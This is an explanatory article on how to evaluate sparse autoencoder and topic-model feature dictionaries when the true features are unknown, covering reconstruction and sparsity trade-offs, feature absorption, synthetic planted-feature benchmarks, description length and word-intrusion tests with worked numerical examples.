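# How to evaluate unsupervised feature dictionaries without ground truth

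## What feature dictionaries are and why their true features are unknown

A feature dictionary is a learned set of patterns whose weighted sums reconstruct the items in a data set, such as documents, images, or the numbers a neural network computes while processing text. The learning is unsupervised, meaning that the algorithm is given no labels for features such as legal terms, Arabic script or surnames. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, researchers use these dictionaries to split a network's internal state into parts small enough to examine one at a time.

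In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) learned dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries from one layer of 512 neurons in a small language model. Dictionaries now reach millions of features, as the title of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) indicates. Many entries look meaningful, such as one that responds to Arabic script and another that responds to DNA sequences, but nobody has a list of the network's real features to check a dictionary against. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric to guide their work, like test error in most machine learning, and found none that satisfied them. Instead, they read the entries, counted how often each was active, measured reconstruction error, and practised on toy models with known features. When Karvonen, Rager and colleagues later released a suite of tests for such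 dictionaries, they described the core challenge similarly: "we don't know how to measure how good an SAE is".

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual tool for learning a dictionary from a network. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer represents each token as a list of numbers called the activation vector, x. The SAE is a second, much simpler network with one hidden layer, which researchers train on millions or billions of these vectors.

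Its encoder multiplies x by a matrix of weights, adds a bias to each result, and replaces negative results with zero (an operation called ReLU):

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

Each number in z is the activity of one latent, which Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, define as a single neuron in the autoencoder's hidden layer. The decoder holds one direction d for each latent and adds these directions up in proportion to the latents' activity, along with a fixed offset c:

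x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

The decoder directions are the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to make the following sum as small as possible on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalizes total activity, which pushes most latents to zero on any given input, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. L0 is the number of latents active on one input, averaged over many inputs. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the most active latents.

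A small example shows the tradeoff between reconstruction error and sparsity. Let x = (1.2, 1.6), and let the dictionary hold three directions: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the encoder uses the same directions as its weights, with biases of −1.7, −1.7 and −0.1, and the offset c is zero. Multiplying x by the weights gives 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. Adding the biases gives −0.5, −0.1 and 1.9, and ReLU leaves z = (0, 0, 1.9). The decoder returns 1.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.14, 1.52), with a squared error of 0.01. At λ = 0.1, the total loss is 0.01 + 0.19 = 0.20. The code z = (1.2, 1.6, 0) would reconstruct x perfectly, but its loss would be 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.28. The loss is therefore lower with one active latent and a small error than with two active latents and no error.

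The true features can't be determined from the activation vector alone. The vector would be the same whether the network stored one feature of strength 2 along d₃ or two features, of strengths 1.2 and 1.6, that happened to occur together. Training favors the single feature because it incurs a smaller penalty. More data helps somewhat, since two independent features would produce many different ratios between the two numbers, while a single feature would produce only 3 to 4. But this inference relies on an assumption about how features occur that nobody has confirmed for a real language model.

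### More features than dimensions

The toy dictionary has three directions in a two-dimensional space, and real dictionaries also usually have more directions than dimensions. They are built this way because of the superposition hypothesis, which is that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that this happens in small networks trained to compress invented features into few dimensions and then recover them. With five features and two dimensions, the outcome depended on how often the features were active. When they were always active, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When they were rarely active, it represented more than two, no longer all at right angles. These features interfere with each other, because activity in one looks like faint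 activity in its neighbours. Rare features are seldom active at the same time, though, and a ReLU can filter out much of the faint noise. Elhage and colleagues had to invent their features because, as they noted, real ones come with no ground truth.

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. One neuron in the model that Bricken and colleagues studied responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Superposition would explain this. As *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out, if features outnumber neurons, some neurons must serve more than one feature. But a neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the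 model is certain of the next token when that feature is present and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two features, even though superposition is impossible in this example.

Neurons are poor units for interpreting a network, and directions may be better. The Arabic-script latent had sizeable weights on 27 neurons, and the neuron that tracked it most closely responded to a mix of non-English languages, so someone inspecting neurons one by one would have missed it.

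### What a correct list would have to contain

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) state the goal formally in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They suppose that each activation vector is a sparse sum of unknown "ground truth" vectors, and that a dictionary succeeds if every one of those vectors has a close match among its entries. Nobody can apply this standard to a language model, because the ground truth vectors are unobserved.

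Researchers have not established that one correct set of features exists. Elhage and colleagues found it hard to define "feature" and worked with three candidate definitions. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description after the fact, although finding similar features in separately trained networks inclined them towards the first view. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating an autoencoder's output as the unique basis and describes its directions as candidates.

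The right number of latents is also unknown. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that was active only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. Other latents covered the apostrophes in words like "we'll" and "don't". Whether the network has one apostrophe feature or several depends on how finely features are divided. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that a dictionary with too few latents must omit or merge concepts, while one with too many will contain duplicates or latents that never fire.

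### Topic models and clusters

Statisticians and computer scientists had already met the same problem in other kinds of data. A topic model describes each document as a mixture of topics, where each topic is a probability distribution over a fixed vocabulary. *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Blei, Ng and Jordan, 2003) presents the standard version. It assumes that each document was generated by randomly drawing a set of topic proportions, then, for each word, drawing a topic from those proportions and a word from that topic. Fitting the model means inferring the topics from the words.

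In a topic model, each topic is a dictionary entry that assigns probabilities to words. In an example from Blei's *Introduction to Probabilistic Topic Models*, a genetics topic gives "gene" a probability of 0.04 and "dna" 0.02. If a document is 70% genetics and 30% a topic that never uses the word "gene", the expected share of "gene" among its words is 0.7 × 0.04 = 2.8%. The expected word frequencies are a weighted sum of topics, just as x̂ is a weighted sum of directions. The weights are often sparse too. When Blei fitted 100 topics to 17,000 articles from the journal *Science*, an example article drew on only a handful of them.

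A topic's entries are words, so a reader can form an opinion of it from the top fifteen. An autoencoder's direction is a list of numbers, so the reader has to infer its meaning from the texts that activate it. However, the basic topic model ignores word order and requires the number of topics to be set in advance. Its weights must also sum to one, so more of one topic always means less of another. A topic model summarises documents, whereas an autoencoder describes the inside of another model, so the autoencoder can also be wrong by including entries that play no part in that model's workings.

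Clustering, which sorts items into groups by similarity, is a related but more restricted method. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *K-SVD*, describe it as an extreme sparse representation, in which each item may use only one dictionary entry, with a weight of exactly one. In k-means, the best-known clustering method, the entries are group centres. K-means assigns each item to its nearest centre, moves the centres to fit their members, and repeats. With the three toy directions as centres, it assigns x = (1.2, 1.6) to (0.6, 0.8), with a squared error of 1.0. If the weight could vary, setting it to 2 would reduce the error to zero. Clustering gives each item one unambiguous label and has long-established statistics for comparing groupings, but it cannot label an article as being about both genetics and computing.

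### Separate questions about quality

People may mean different things when they call a dictionary good. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies and distinguished between recovery of a known structure, meaning, faithfulness to the model's computation, and usefulness. They note that the definitions don't guarantee that these will agree. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also treats stability as a separate dimension. An evaluation of any feature dictionary needs to assess these five properties separately.

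Explained variance (the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures) measures how well an autoencoder fits the data, and perplexity (how badly a model predicts unseen words) does the same for a topic model. A good fit guarantees little else. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) observe in *SAEBench* that an autoencoder with unlimited latents and an L0 of one (one active latent per activation) could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly and still offer no insight, because it would simply put each activation in its own cluster.

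Blei saw no technical reason why a topic model that predicts held-out text better should be easier to interpret. Researchers therefore test directly whether a dictionary's entries make sense to a person, for instance with intrusion tests, in which a judge must spot the one item that does not belong.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that training the same autoencoder twice on the same data might yield different concepts, and argues that runs must agree before any ground truth can be found. But agreement is not enough. Lamsiyah and colleagues stress that a feature's recurrence does not validate its meaning, and two runs can share a mistake.

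An autoencoder is trained only on a model's activations, so a latent could reflect a pattern in the text that the model doesn't use. To check this, Bricken and colleagues subtracted the Arabic-script latent's contribution and found that the model got worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens. But such edits can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a case in which an edit changed the model's answer through a route that was unused until the edit activated it.

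Whether latents are useful depends on the task. Latents that track a text's language can help steer a model's output language, but they hinder a search system meant to match meanings across languages, and one such system works by removing them.

### Validity, reliability and some basic measures

Any score used to answer one of these questions also needs checking. Reliability is the degree to which a score stays the same when arbitrary choices in the measurement change. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) tests this for scores based on written descriptions of latents by varying the text corpus, the sample of examples, the language model that writes the description, and the wording of the description. If paraphrasing a description changes the score, the score depends on the wording. Reliability is about scoring the same finished dictionary repeatedly, so it differs from stability, which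 is about what happens when someone trains a new one.

A score is valid to the degree that it measures what it is meant to measure. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) points out that an arbitrary but repeatable function of the latents would pass a repeatability test. Chanin needed a known answer to check validity, and so trained autoencoders on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions.

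Cosine similarity measures how closely a learned direction matches a known one. It is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. In the toy dictionary, d₁ and d₃ have a similarity of 0.6, while x and d₃ have a similarity of 1 even though x is twice as long.

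Correlation compares activity instead of direction. It measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together across many examples once each one's average is subtracted, again on a scale from −1 to 1. Bricken and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between their Arabic-script latent and a rule-based score for Arabic script, over 40 million tokens. The latent's correlation with its counterpart in a second network, trained from a different random start, was 0.91.

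Such figures mean little without a chance level, the score that guessing or random parts would get. Of the tokens that activated the Arabic-script latent, 81% were in Arabic script, compared with the 0.13% expected from a latent firing at random, which is the script's share of the training text. Chance levels can also be high. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero, but the best match to a given direction among 131,072 random ones has a similarity of about 0.2. Raw accuracy is even less informative for rare features, since a rule that never answers "Arabic" would be right 99.87% of the time.

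AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids that problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose two positives score 0.9 and 0.4, and three negatives score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The positive scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, however rare the positives are. Heap and colleagues use AUROC to grade written descriptions of latents by how well a language model, given the description, can recognise text that activates the latent. A rare feature can still be hard to pick out when the AUROC is high. If one token in a thousand is positive and the AUROC is 0.99, about ten of the 999 negatives will on average score higher than the positive.

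## Reconstruction, sparsity and likelihood as measures of quality

Fit is the easiest of these properties to measure because it requires no labels or judges. Researchers have tested whether it leads to the right features by using data in which they planted the true features.

### Explained variance and loss recovered

Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the spread of the activations:

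explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the average activation vector. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a dictionary that always returned x̄ would score 0. If the average squared distance is 50 between activations and their mean, and 10 between activations and their reconstructions, the explained variance is 1 − 10/50 = 0.8.

This formula treats every direction in the activations alike, although the network may depend on a small component and ignore a large one. Loss recovered addresses this by running the network on the reconstructions. The loss is the network's average error in predicting the next token (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one). Karvonen and colleagues define the score as

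loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

where H_orig is the normal loss, H* is the loss when reconstructions replace the activations, and H₀ is the loss when zeros replace them. Suppose these are 3.0, 3.3 and 12.0. The score is then 8.7/9.0, or about 0.97. That sounds nearly perfect, but only because zeros do so much damage. A loss increase of 0.3 means that the probability of the correct token has typically fallen by a factor of 1.35, so it helps to report the raw increase as well.

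### Held-out likelihood and perplexity

A topic model has no activations to rebuild. Its fit is the probability it assigns to held-out documents, meaning documents that played no part in fitting it. Researchers usually convert this to perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(log p(w₁) + … + log p(w_N)) / N)

where p(w) is the probability the model gave to each of the N held-out words. If a model gives two words probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01, their geometric mean is 0.02 and the perplexity is 50. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words, so lower is better. The same conversion works for a language model, and the losses of 3.0 and 3.3 above correspond to perplexities of about 20 and 27.

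Holding documents out matters because a model with enough topics can memorize its training documents. But the topic proportions of a new document are unknown. One common solution is to estimate them from half of the document's words and score the model on the other half. Perplexity measures the quality of the topics as a set, not individually, and it can disagree with human judgement, as the section on intrusion tests describes.

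### The trade-off between L0 and reconstruction

An autoencoder's fit generally improves when more latents may be active at once. A dictionary with an explained variance of 0.80 at an L0 of 80 is therefore not clearly better than one with 0.75 at an L0 of 40. To compare designs fairly, researchers train each one at several sparsity levels and plot fit against L0. One design is better than another if its curve is higher at every L0. Karvonen and colleagues recommend covering L0 values from 20 to 200.

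They regard this curve as "necessary but not sufficient", and their results on more than 200 autoencoders show why. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents, k, on each input, while BatchTopK keeps an average of k per input across a batch. A Matryoshka autoencoder adds nested groups of latents, each of which includes the previous group and must reconstruct the input by itself. Matryoshka autoencoders had worse curves than TopK and BatchTopK, but they did best on five of the suite's eight measures at typical sparsity levels. They often lost this advantage above an L0 of 200.

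Reconstruction error is at least precise. When Chanin followed four very different autoencoders through training, it separated them more clearly and fluctuated less than any other score in the suite. That precision makes it tempting to rely on, whether or not it measures dictionary quality.

### How a perfect fit can hide a wrong dictionary

Suppose a network has an "animal" feature and a "dog" feature, with orthogonal directions a and g and strength 1 each. Every dog is an animal, so the activation is a + g on dogs and a on other animals.

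The true dictionary contains a and g. On a dog, both latents have activity 1, so the L1 penalty (total activity) is 2. If we replace g with the unit vector (a + g)/√2, which combines both features, this latent alone reconstructs a dog exactly at activity √2. The L1 penalty falls to about 1.41, and the number of active latents falls from two to one. The "animal" latent must then be inactive on dogs, which the encoder can achieve by giving it the weights a − g, since these yield 1 on a cat and 0 on a dog.

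Both dictionaries have an explained variance of 1. If 25% of inputs are animals and 5% are dogs, the average L1 norm is 0.30 for the true dictionary and 0.27 for the altered one, and the L0 is 0.30 and 0.25 respectively. Training therefore favours the altered dictionary, in which the "animal" latent does not activate on a fifth of all animals.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this problem feature absorption, because the specific latent absorbs the direction of the general one. They proved that the sparsity cost falls steadily as the specific latent takes over more of the general feature, while reconstruction stays perfect. Their proof lets the absorbing direction grow longer than one, which brings the cost on a dog down from 2 to 1. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, keep all directions at unit length. If the "dog" latent takes over a fraction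 α of the animal direction, the cost in their analysis is

(1 − α) + √(α² + 1)

which falls from 2 at α = 0 to 1.62 at α = ½ and 1.41 at α = 1. They also showed that TopK, which has no L1 penalty, favours full absorption because it frees one of the k places for another latent.

### Evidence for absorption

Chanin and colleagues first trained a four-latent autoencoder on four planted features. It recovered all of them when they occurred independently. When a specific feature could occur only alongside a general one, the autoencoder learned the absorbed version of that pair and still recovered the other two features. Absorption was partial when the specific feature appeared with the general one 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. The general latent then fired on the pair, but more weakly than it should have.

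They then looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, using a task with known answers, naming a word's first letter. One latent seemed to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its firings that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it detects), was 0.81. But it did not fire on the word "short", where a latent for variants of that word fired instead.

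To test whether the "short" latent carried the missing information, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to labelled activations, to find the direction for "starts with S". The "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with this direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Switching it off damaged the model's spelling of "short" far more than switching off any other latent. After they removed the probe's direction from the latent, switching it off had no significant effect. This is good evidence that the network itself was using the absorbed component.

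To measure absorption more generally, Chanin and colleagues counted words for which the probe was correct, all the main latents for the letter were inactive, and one other latent aligned with the probe had by far the largest effect on the spelling. The absorption rate is this count divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. The rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries, and they found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate is probably an underestimate, because it excludes cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent fires weakly. Most of the evidence concerns spelling, which is easy to check but may not be typical of what a model represents.

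In feature splitting, a larger dictionary divides one general latent into several narrower ones. "Math" might become "algebra" and "geometry". Chanin and colleagues detect a split by adding latents to a probe one at a time and checking whether F1 jumps by more than 0.03. In one Gemma autoencoder, the letter L had separate latents for uppercase and lowercase. Together they covered the letter, and their labels were accurate, so splitting may do no harm. Absorption is worse because a label such as "starts with S" looks right but has exceptions that are hard to guess.

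Changing the sparsity penalty can make the true dictionary score better than one with absorption. Jin and colleagues add a penalty that squares each latent's activations, sums them across the batch and takes the square root. In their example of a batch with four cats and one dog, both dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly, so the penalty determines which has the lower loss. The ordinary L1 penalty is 6 for the true dictionary and 5.41 for the absorbing one, while the batch penalty is √5 + 1 = 3.24 for the true dictionary and 2 + √2 = 3.41 for the absorbing one. The batch penalty works best when the general feature often occurs without the specific one, and the necessary condition held in 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked.

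### A test with 3,200 planted features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested at a larger scale whether good reconstruction implies recovery of the true features. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, or 32 per dimension, whereas earlier synthetic tests had typically used about two. They built each artificial activation by adding together an average of 20 features at slightly varying strengths.

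In the uniform setting, every feature was active on 0.625% of inputs. In the long-tailed setting, which is closer to what researchers see in language models, the most common features were active on about one input in 16 and the rarest on about one in 316,000.

The researchers trained four kinds of autoencoder: TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU, which learns a threshold below which a latent stays at zero. Each had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the ground truth. They measured the recovery of each planted feature as its cosine similarity with the nearest decoder direction.

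In the uniform setting, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. In the long-tailed setting, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7 to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Matryoshka found slightly more of the mid-frequency features but missed some of the most frequent ones.

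Training favors frequent features because it minimizes average error. Leaving out a feature increases the error by roughly its squared strength multiplied by how often it occurs, so omitting one of the most common features here adds about 20,000 times as much error as omitting one of the rarest. With these frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%, so a dictionary could miss more than half of the features and lose only about 1% of the activity.

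Frequency can't explain the failures in the uniform setting, where all features were equally common. With so many directions in so few dimensions, many combinations of wrong directions can add up to nearly the right vector. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict sparsity limit on every input leaves less room for such alternatives than the softer limits of the other designs. They call TopK's advantage an artifact of the simplified setup rather than evidence that it is generally better, because the advantage disappeared when they compared trained and partly random dictionaries on real activations.

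### Other synthetic benchmarks

The planted features in that experiment were independent, but real features presumably are not. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger test, the 16,384-feature one that Chanin later used to check benchmark scores. About two-thirds of its features belong to hierarchies like the one linking "animal" and "dog", and some features tend to occur together. It also has fewer active features relative to the number of dimensions, about 34 in 768 instead of 20 in 100. The autoencoders have only 4,096 latents because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that real dictionaries are smaller than the set of features they are meant to find.

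Here too, the autoencoders that reconstructed best recovered features poorly. These were Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit's explained variance rose while its recovery fell, which suggests that it was using accidental overlaps between directions. Matryoshka autoencoders had poor reconstruction but the best recovery. Even so, their latents identified their matching features with an F1 of only about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for probes trained on labels, so the information was present in the activations but the autoencoders failed to isolate it.

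Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on this benchmark and got a different ranking. The table lists their results in order of explained variance. The last column is the cosine similarity between each planted feature and its nearest latent, averaged over the planted features.

| Design | Latents active (k) | Explained variance | Mean best cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 100 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
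| TopK | 20 | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| BatchTopK | 100 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 100 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| JumpReLU | 20 | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| Matryoshka | 100 | 0.840 | 0.375 |
| BatchTopK | 20 | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 20 | 0.773 | 0.309 |

Matryoshka comes last at each sparsity level, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ranked it first among the designs they tested, which did not include plain TopK. The two groups used different training settings and recovery scores, and it is unclear which difference explains the conflict.

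Korznikov and colleagues read these results as confirming their earlier finding, but the table supports only part of it. High explained variance doesn't guarantee recovery, since BatchTopK reached 0.891 with an average cosine below 0.5. However, sorting the eight runs by explained variance gives almost the same order as sorting them by recovery. Fit may therefore be a reasonable way to rank similar designs on the same data, but a poor one when a design such as Matching Pursuit can improve fit without improving recovery.

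Recovery scores also need care, because the list of features a dictionary recovers can vary more between training runs than the average best cosine similarity does. Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, trained small dictionaries on planted features from three random starts. At a standard cosine threshold, 55% of the features counted as recovered in some runs but not in others, while the average best cosine similarity changed by at most 0.0054.

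### Description length

L0 counts active latents but ignores how many latents the dictionary contains. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose measuring both in bits. Imagine sending activations to someone who already has the decoder. For each active latent, the sender must specify which latent it is and how strongly it fires. With D latents and B bits for each strength, the cost per input is at most about

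L0 × (B + log₂ D)

Among dictionaries whose error stays within a chosen tolerance, the best one gives the shortest description of the data. The decoder also takes bits to send, but only once, so its share of the total length becomes negligible for a large data set.

For an autoencoder on GPT-2 with an L0 of 65, 25,000 latents and 7 bits per strength, the description takes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending GPT-2's 768 raw activation values at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens has an L0 of 1, but identifying the latent takes 1,999 bits, for a total of 2,006. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for this case, apparently because they multiplied two terms that their formula adds. The autoencoder still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin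 than they report. The comparison also somewhat favors the autoencoder, as they acknowledge, because it captures only 93% of the variance, while the alternatives lose nothing.

A test of the method on images of handwritten digits compared autoencoders with the same reconstruction error. The latents in the sparsest dictionaries resembled whole digits from the data set, and those in the densest resembled small fragments. The shortest description came from a dictionary of pen strokes that many digits could share.

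Description length can also discourage needless splitting. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for each of two features, and each feature occurs on 10% of inputs. Adding a third latent that replaces both when the features occur together always lowers L0. But if the features are independent, it raises the average description length from 0.938 to 0.954 bits, counting only which latents are active. If they occur together on 5% of inputs, it lowers the average to 0.859 bits, so the extra latent is worth having.

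The result depends on the code. In the animal example, sending the two true latents separately takes 1.10 bits per input and sending the two absorbing latents takes 1.01, so description length favours absorption, as L1 does. But if the sender mentions dogs only when "animal" is active, the true features take 0.99 bits, which is the shortest description. Ayonrinde and colleagues proved that such a hierarchical code always beats separate latents for "bird" and "other animal". An evaluator who doesn't know the hierarchy would have to discover or assume it.

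The evaluator must also choose the error tolerance and the precision of the strengths, and different choices can select different dictionaries. Ayonrinde and colleagues do not guarantee that the features an autoencoder finds are the true generating factors. Rare features remain a particular problem. Omitting one barely changes the average error, so it can shorten the description while keeping the dictionary within the tolerance.

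## Intrusion tests with human and model judges

An intrusion test measures whether a dictionary entry makes sense to a person. The tester takes several items that belong to one entry, adds an intruder that does not, and asks a judge to find it. If the entry's items have something recognisable in common, the intruder should stand out. The judge doesn't have to name what the items share, so the test needs no labels or written descriptions.

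### Word intrusion

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Gerrish and colleagues, 2009) introduced the intrusion test for topic models. Judges see six words in shuffled order and try to pick out the intruder. Five are the topic's most probable words. The sixth is improbable in that topic, so it is unlikely to fit the theme, but highly probable in another, so judges don't reject it just because it is rare. In the paper's illustration, most people readily pick "apple" out of dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, but they guess when shown car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire, because those words have no common theme.

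A topic's score, called model precision, is the share of judges who find the true intruder:

MP = (1/S) × Σ 1(iₛ = ω)

Here S is the number of judges, iₛ is the word that judge s chose, ω is the true intruder, and 1(…) equals 1 if iₛ matches ω and 0 otherwise. If six of eight judges find the intruder, the model precision is 0.75.

One topic from a collection of *New York Times* articles had the top words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight judges picked "taxis" as the intruder, although it was one of the topic's own words. The topic's precision was therefore at most 1/8, below the 1/6 expected from guessing, even though four of its five words belong together. A low score can come from a clear theme with one stray word or from no theme at all. Readers can tell the two cases apart from the judges' individual choices, which would be more scattered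 without a theme.

Chang and colleagues also found that precision tended to be lower when the displayed words had more meanings listed in WordNet, a dictionary database, though the correlation was weak (−0.24).

### How many correct answers rule out guessing

If a judge guesses with probability p of being right, the probability of at least k correct answers out of n is

P(at least k) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

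where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i answers out of n. With six words and eight judges, p is 1/6. Three or more correct answers would occur by luck 13% of the time, and four or more 3% of the time. A topic therefore needs four correct answers, or a precision of 0.5, to beat chance at the usual 5% level.

This calculation assumes that the judges guess independently. But all eight see the same six words, so they can all pick a word that looks odd for some unrelated reason. If that word is the intruder, a meaningless topic gets a perfect score. Using several different intruders per topic reduces this risk.

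Later versions of the test often use five items, so p is 1/5. In ten trials, guessing gives four or more correct answers 12% of the time and five or more 3.3% of the time, so the threshold is five. About 33 of 1,000 meaningless latents would still pass at that threshold. With a threshold of seven, only about one would pass.

Ten trials are also too few to detect many weak but real patterns. If the judge finds a latent's intruder 40% of the time, twice the chance rate, it would give the five correct answers needed to pass in only 37% of tests. With 50 trials the threshold is 16, and the same latent would pass about 90% of the time. The extra trials barely change the number of meaningless latents that pass, because both thresholds are set at the 5% level.

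### Topic intrusion

A topic model also assigns topics to each document. Word intrusion doesn't test these assignments, so Chang and colleagues devised a second task that does. The judge sees a document's title and opening sentences along with four topics, each represented by its eight most probable words, and picks the topic that does not belong. Three of the topics are those with the most weight in the document, and the fourth is chosen at random from those with low weight.

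The score for a document d, called the topic log odds, takes into account how wrong each mistake was:

TLO = (1/S) × Σ (log θ* − log θₛ)

where θ* is the weight the model gave to the true intruder and θₛ is the weight it gave to the topic that judge s chose. A correct choice contributes zero. Suppose the intruder has a weight of 0.01, six of eight judges find it, and two choose a topic with a weight of 0.1. The score is 2 × ln(0.01/0.1)/8, or −0.58. If those two had instead rejected the document's main topic, with a weight of 0.5, the score would be −0.98. Zero is the highest possible score. Among Wikipedia articles, "Lindy Hop" scored high because its subject is narrow, while "Book", which covers history, science and commerce, scored low.

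A model can do well on this log-odds score by giving every topic nearly the same weight. In *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation*, Bhatia, Lau and Baldwin (2017) deliberately built such a model by sorting words into 100 clusters of similar meaning and giving each document nearly equal weights on all of them. When all weights are close to 0.01, a wrong choice barely lowers the score, since ln(0.0099/0.0101) is about −0.02. On Associated Press news articles, this model scored −0.12, better than the −0.78 of latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the standard topic model. Yet judges found the true intruder 39% of the time for the equal-weight model, compared with 84% for LDA and 25% by chance. When judges rated each model's top topic for a document from 0 to 3, LDA averaged 1.26 and the equal-weight model 0.41. Counting correct answers is therefore safer than using log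 odds.

Bhatia and colleagues also found that judges who saw only the start of a document sometimes rejected a topic that matched a later part.

### Better likelihood, less interpretable topics

Chang and colleagues applied both tasks to three kinds of topic model. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) fits the topic proportions of each training document separately. LDA draws all documents' proportions from one shared distribution, in which topics occur almost independently. The correlated topic model (CTM) can also represent topics that tend to occur together. They fitted each model with 50, 100 and 150 topics to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and to 10,000 Wikipedia articles, holding out 20% of the documents to measure likelihood. Eight workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged each item.

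CTM usually predicted the held-out documents best. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, its average log likelihood per word was −7.39, compared with −7.43 for LDA and −7.44 for pLSI. But its topics scored worst with the judges, while LDA's usually scored best at word intrusion. Models with more topics also generally had better likelihoods, but their topics tended to be harder for people to interpret. Chang and colleagues suggest that topics become less useful to people as they get finer-grained.

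The study is strong evidence that likelihood cannot replace human judgement, but weaker evidence that a better likelihood makes topics worse, because it had only nine fitted models per corpus and the perplexities of the three kinds differed by only a few percent. Hoyle and colleagues later examined how many judges such comparisons need for adequate statistical power. The test may also have been unfair to CTM, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge. If a model has closely related topics on courts and policing, "officer" could be the intruder among "judge", "trial", "jury", "lawyer" and "verdict". The intruder would then be hard to spot even though the topic is coherent.

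### From word vectors to image units

Word intrusion soon spread to word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. A tester treats each position in the list, called a dimension, as a topic, and the words with the highest values in that dimension as the topic's top words. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) describes the test as the de facto standard for judging whether these dimensions are interpretable.

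In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) used the intrusion test on an early relative of today's sparse autoencoders. They trained an autoencoder to turn word vectors of 300 numbers into sparse vectors of 1,000 numbers. Each test item combined a dimension's top four words with an intruder, a word that ranked in the bottom half for that dimension but in the top 10% for another. Three workers judged each of 300 sampled dimensions, and the majority answer counted.

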